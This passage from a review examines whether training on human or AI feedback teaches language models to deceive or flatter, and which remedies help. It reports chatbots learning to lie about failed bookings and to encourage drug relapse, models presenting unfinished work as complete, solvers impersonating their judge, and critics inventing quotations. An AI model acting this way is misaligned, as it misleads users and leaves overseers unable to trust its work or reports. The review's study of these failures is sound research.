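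Only a human study could settle that, and the auditors did not run one. They also did not rerun the programming task or the setting with the QuALITY reward model, which has the same blind spot. They found milder faults in the programming task's setup, which cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

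### The reply, and what survives

Wen and colleagues replied in the audit's original December 2025 post. They called their work a "model organism", a deliberately simplified case for study, and said the flaws in the reward models were part of its design. They had neither instructed the model to deceive nor rewarded deception as such, so they still considered the effect on human judges unintended. They said that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software and that many companies cannot afford to do otherwise. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long article.

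The point about intent is fair, because every reward model has flaws and using one does not mean a developer is trying to produce deception. The defence of leaving out the passage is weaker. The study's own judges were short of time but could still search the passage for a quotation, whereas the reward model could not check anything. The people whose verdicts the QuALITY reward model was based on also lacked the full story, but according to the auditors, they had a tool that verified quotations.

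The auditors also complain that the paper never mentions that the passage was missing from the reward model's inputs. An appendix table does list those inputs without the passage. But it also omits the passage from the language model's inputs, even though the code supplied part of it, so readers could hardly have worked out the design from the table.

The human measurements still hold after the audit. People who were paid to catch wrong answers accepted many more of them after the models were trained. But the study does not establish that a sound RLHF pipeline produces such models. In its reading experiments, the rewards were learned from human judgments, but the evidence needed to judge correctness was hidden. Its programming experiment has less serious problems, but the reward was a hand-written rule. Other papers have treated the finding as more settled. For example, *The Policy Cliff*,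 which appeared before the audit, calls it "compelling" evidence that RLHF can push a model into persuasive sophistry.

### When the model can tell who is judging

The auditors accept that training on human feedback can reward deception, but they think the evidence is better for user feedback, where products such as the April 2025 version of ChatGPT have already gone wrong. Carroll had earlier co-led a study of training on user feedback, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). Language models played users who talked to a chatbot, Llama 3 8B, and gave it a thumbs up or down. The researchers repeatedly retrained the chatbot on those reactions.

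In one scenario, the user asked for a booking and the booking tool failed, but the user could not see the error. Users tended to give a thumbs down when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to talk the user out of the trip. In another scenario, users described harmful urges, such as a wish to return to drugs, and rewarded the chatbot for supporting those urges, so it learned to encourage them.

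Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the second scenario exploitable in this way. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and continued to give everyone else appropriate advice. The amplification condition derived by Shapira and colleagues helps explain why the other 98% did not prevent this. The condition applies to each prompt separately, so disapproval from other users does not lower the reward on a prompt that describes a dependent, easily persuaded user.

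Existing tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly did not detect the change. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training did little to prevent it, even when that data made up as much as three quarters of the total. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, however, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying but not from steering users away from booking, which is harder to notice.

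Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what works on annotators in general. The user study is limited because the researchers chose what the simulated users would reward, and they acknowledge that one of their scenarios was unrealistic. They cited the experiment by Wen and colleagues, which used real judges, as support for their results, but Carroll's later audit weakens that support.

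### Newer evidence on convincing errors

Two studies from 2026 measured how easily AI explanations sway people, but neither tested whether RLHF makes the explanations more persuasive. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer difficult reasoning questions and then discuss some of them with a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to defend. When participants never learned which answers were right, a chatbot that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the accurate chatbot 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21% of the time. Annotators who never find out whether their verdicts were right can't adjust in this way.

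Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people to judge AI answers, half of them wrong, to hard science and mathematics problems. Adding an explanation that argued for the answer raised overall acceptance from 57% to 66%. Acceptance of correct answers rose from 61% to 75%. The other figures imply that acceptance of wrong answers rose only from about 54% to 57%, a difference that could easily be chance with 25 people in each group. The share of accurate verdicts rose from 54% to 58%. The explanations therefore helped people recognise correct answers more than they misled them about wrong ones, so the figures do not quite support the paper's description of such explanations as persuasive but not informative.

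Evidence from recent commercial models is less systematic. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes working with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult tasks. The models often left out the hardest parts, presented the work as finished, and mentioned the gaps vaguely or not at all. Some of their write-ups convinced other AI models reviewing the work, occasionally even when the reviewer was told to look for that kind of cheating.

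These are one user's impressions of unusually demanding work, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. According to the post, the problem comes from how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning, and that grading need not involve human approval. When the researcher asked Claude directly whether it had completed all the instructions, it typically said at once that it had not. This differs from the small models of 2024, whose errors a probe could not find.

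## What reduces the problem, and what each remedy assumes

Developers can try to improve the human judgments behind RLHF, correct the reward, give judges help with hard tasks, or rely less on human approval.

Better judgments and a corrected reward stay within RLHF as Casper and colleagues define it, and so do critique and debate if a person gives the verdict. Automatic checks and AI judges fall outside that definition because they replace the human evaluations. They could therefore in principle avoid the limitation that Casper and colleagues call fundamental, although AI judges have their own weaknesses.

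### Better judgments

The simplest remedy is to show judges everything they need to check an answer. When Chandna and colleagues restored the missing story to the reading experiment and made other changes, accuracy rose during training instead of staying flat. But the judge in that run was a reward model, which processes all the text it receives, while people may not. The labellers in the 2022 critique study had the whole source text and no time limit, yet on their own they missed most of the planted flaws. Extra material helps only if judges have the skill and the incentive to use it.

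Developers can also have someone other than the prompt's author judge the answers. This would produce less sycophantic models if Shapira and colleagues' untested conjecture is right.

The benefit of using independent labellers instead of the prompt's author would depend on how common the author's misconception is. Suppose people who hold it, including the author, choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 30% of the time. If a fifth of independent labellers share the misconception, they choose agreement 40% of the time overall, so the reward favours correction. If three fifths share it, they choose agreement 60% of the time, and the reward still favours agreement. Independent labellers may also like a supportive tone, and they know less than the author about whether personal advice fits the author's situation.

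Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend auditing preference data before training on it. A developer would sort comparisons by whether the user's claim was valid, how open the user seemed to disagreement, and what the claim was about. The developer would then reweight the data so it does not favour agreement where users need correction. The researchers did not train a model on reweighted data.

In the earlier example, annotators chose agreement 60% of the time on valid claims and 45% on invalid ones, and agreement won 57% of all comparisons. Reweighting the data so that valid and invalid claims count equally lowers this to 52.5%, and it reaches 50% only when invalid claims carry two thirds of the weight. At that point, a reward model that cannot tell valid claims from invalid ones would learn no preference for agreement or for the truth.

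Reweighting also assumes that annotators judge invalid claims well. Chatbot Arena voters judged invalid moral claims badly, so giving those comparisons more weight would make the reward more sycophantic. A developer would have to relabel or drop them.

### A penalty on false agreement

Shapira and colleagues also propose a correction that leaves the human judgments alone. It subtracts a penalty, λ, from the reward of every answer that agrees with a user's false belief. Without the penalty, agreement spreads when m1, the average of exp(β·reward) among agreeing answers, exceeds m0, the average among corrections. Subtracting λ from every agreeing answer's reward multiplies m1 by exp(−β·λ). The share of agreeing answers therefore stays at its original level if

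m1·exp(−β·λ) = m0.

Solving for λ gives (1/β)·log(m1/m0). If m1 is already smaller than m0, this is negative and would act as a bonus for agreement, so the full formula sets the penalty to zero in that case:

λ = max(0, (1/β)·log(m1/m0)).

Suppose again that 30% of the original answers agree with the mistake and get a reward of 1, while corrections get 0.5. The ratio m1/m0 is exp(0.5·β), so the penalty λ is 0.5 whatever β is. With the penalty, agreement and correction earn the same reward, and the share of answers that agree stays at 30% however strong the optimisation. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that agree with the false belief no more often than the original did, the penalty produces the one closest to the result of ordinary RLHF.

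The guarantee covers only increases in sycophancy, so a model that was sycophantic before reinforcement learning, as the one behind Claude 2 was, would stay that way. The penalty is also the same for every agreeing answer, however persuasive it is. In the earlier case, one agreeing answer in ten is unusually convincing and earns a far higher reward than the rest. At β = 4, a penalty of about 0.93 brings agreement back to 30%, but nearly all the remaining agreeing answers are the convincing ones, which grow from 3% of all answers to about 30%.

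Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief, because calculating a separate one for each prompt would take a lot of computation and might not work on new prompts. The single penalty keeps average sycophancy across these prompts steady, but sycophancy can still rise on some and fall on others.

Both versions require the developer to know which beliefs are false, and the annotators often got this wrong. They also need a reliable detector of agreement. An answer can endorse a belief through selective framing without stating it. Shapira and colleagues also warn that a model trained against a detector may learn to exploit the detector's errors. They have not trained a model with the correction.

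Papadatos and Freedman (2024) tested an earlier, simpler version of the idea in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a probe to recognise sycophantic answers from a reward model's internal activations. They used about 400 labelled examples, and the probe classified 94% of the test examples correctly. They then subtracted the probe's score from the reward.

To test the corrected reward, they had a language model comment on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, and kept the highest-scoring of up to 32 comments for each poem. Choosing from more comments made the feedback follow the user's opinion more closely with the original reward and less closely with the corrected one.

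This was a fairly easy test for the probe. Its training examples included feedback on other poems, and 32 answers from a fixed model offer few chances to find one that fools it. Reinforcement learning would search far more extensively for such an answer, but Papadatos and Freedman did not try it. They acknowledge that probes can be brittle. The probe that Wen and colleagues used on faulty programs failed even though nobody had trained the model to evade it.

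### Critique and debate

Some answers are too hard for a person to judge without help. In critique, an AI model points out possible flaws, as it did for the labellers in the 2022 study. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Supporters of debate assume that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so the debater with the correct answer should have the advantage.

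*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate protects a judge while a model trains against it. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. The Google DeepMind researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve competition-style maths problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each final answer was right.

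In the debate version, a critic argued against the solution before the judge voted. One model learned to be both solver and critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. The researchers kept the judge fixed during training and did not show it the known answers, which they used to measure accuracy. For comparison, they trained one solver using the judge without a critic and another on the known answers.

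| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

At peak accuracy, the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the unaided judge and the known answers. It made a larger difference after the peak, when accuracy stayed nearly as high with the critic but fell with the judge alone, even as the reward kept rising. In the judge-only runs, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and these appeared in almost every solution by 60% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The critic's stability is valuable on tasks without known answers, where a developer cannot see when accuracy starts to fall. Some of it may reflect slower learning, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate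 and only half of each batch trained the solver.

The critic's reward also encouraged it to mislead, because the reward was higher whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no difference by the end of training. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy to nearly the level reached with the stronger judge.

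Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the critic. They cite a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues in which the solver's accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues also had the judge compare two solutions, as annotators usually do in RLHF, and the solver learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time.

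Another of their experiments suggests that the judge limits what a critic can achieve. A critic learned to identify wrong solutions accurately when they trained it on the known answers, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict.

### Does debate help human judges?

Debate suits maths because a critic can often point to a specific false step. An AI judge may also react differently from a person. The best recent evidence on people comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people for five experiments on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read or took part in an exchange with AI models, and chose again.

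Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the comparison condition, consultancy, a single model argued for an assigned statement, and participants could question the model. The assigned statement was false half the time. Carro and colleagues use consultancy to represent ordinary RLHF, where a judge hears only one side. Accuracy under consultancy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

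The improvement after debate is unlikely to be chance, but the advantage over consultancy is less certain. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and it finished only nine points higher. Judging by the percentages, each group had fewer than 100 people, so a nine-point difference could be luck. Even after a debate, people did only moderately better than guessing, though they were more often correct when they were confident. In a larger pool of participants who had read debates, 61% of all answers were correct, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100.

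AI judges in the same study benefited less reliably. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while the much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%. Because people and AI judges responded differently, it is risky to assume that the DeepMind result applies to people. Carro and colleagues also did not train their debaters, so their experiment cannot show how people would cope with a critic that has learned how to win from thousands of verdicts.

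Earlier studies with human judges had mixed results. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges reached 84% accuracy after debates between people and 74% after hearing from a single human adviser, a method called consultancy. With AI models in those roles, accuracy was 78% after debate and 80% after consultancy. Debate had no advantage there partly because the AI advisers of the time were poor at arguing for wrong answers, so judges had less need of an opponent to expose them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate beat consultancy overall on claims about COVID-19, but most of the benefit went to people who already accepted the scientific consensus. Those sceptical of it changed their answers in similar ways under both methods, which is discouraging for a remedy meant to correct mistaken judges.

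Help may be safer if it doesn't argue for any verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. A typical rater was right 75% of the time, a majority vote of raters 81%, and an AI fact-checker 88%. The researchers then accepted the AI's verdict when it was confident and sent the other 280 sentences to people, which raised accuracy to 89%. Giving those people the AI's search results and selected quotations raised it to 91%.

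When the assistant showed its verdict and confidence along with the evidence, people relied on it too much. Showing only the evidence avoided this, but the benefit disappeared as raters became more practised. The method assumes that the AI is less confident when it is wrong and that the evidence is fair. A model rewarded for approval could learn to select quotations that support its answer.

### Automatic checks and AI judges

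An automatically checked reward replaces the judge with a program that compares the final answer with a known solution or runs code against a set of tests, so a persuasive explanation does not increase the reward. Switching to such a reward ended the inflation in Zhou's experiment.

An automatic check has to cover what the developer cares about. Wen and colleagues' two-test programming reward was automatic, yet it still led to errors that people found harder to catch. A check on the final answer also gives full credit to a correct answer reached through bad reasoning. In the DeepMind study, the model trained on known answers showed a much larger gap between its reward on training problems and on new ones than the models trained with a judge, and the researchers do not know why.

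A program usually can't decide whether personal advice, a long analysis or a summary of a complicated document is right as a whole, but it can check parts, such as whether a quotation appears in the source. For the rest, developers can use AI judges, which cost less than annotators and follow written criteria. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for such methods, because they trace sycophancy to human preferences.

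Papadatos and Freedman found a case that fits this view. Their second reward model, Starling-RM, was trained only on AI-generated preferences. Selecting its highest-scoring answers from a larger set made feedback on poems less sycophantic, even without the probe. They suggest that the lack of direct human bias may be one reason, but the model may also have been too small to learn to reward sycophancy.

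An AI judge's instructions can also reintroduce the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for 20 values, including supportiveness and empathy. Their request didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics rewarded it. The one for social harmony favoured responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

For each value, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, once with a rubric that stressed the value and once with a rubric that stressed its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the models agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages on average under the first set of rubrics and 36.9% under the second, a gap of 2.95 percentage points. Training with a neutral judge produced a rate of 37.9%. The gap grew throughout training, from 0.3 points after ten steps, and by the end it was positive for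 all 20 values.

The researchers had searched several thousand values for ones likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. When they picked 20 values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The experiment therefore demonstrates a mechanism, but its 2.95-point result is not an estimate of how much sycophancy a typical AI judge adds.

Casper and colleagues call the underlying difficulty a bootstrapping problem, because a developer who uses an AI judge must first make sure that the judge is aligned. People write the judge's instructions and supply its training data. Checking its verdicts on open-ended answers requires the same human judgment that the judge was supposed to replace.
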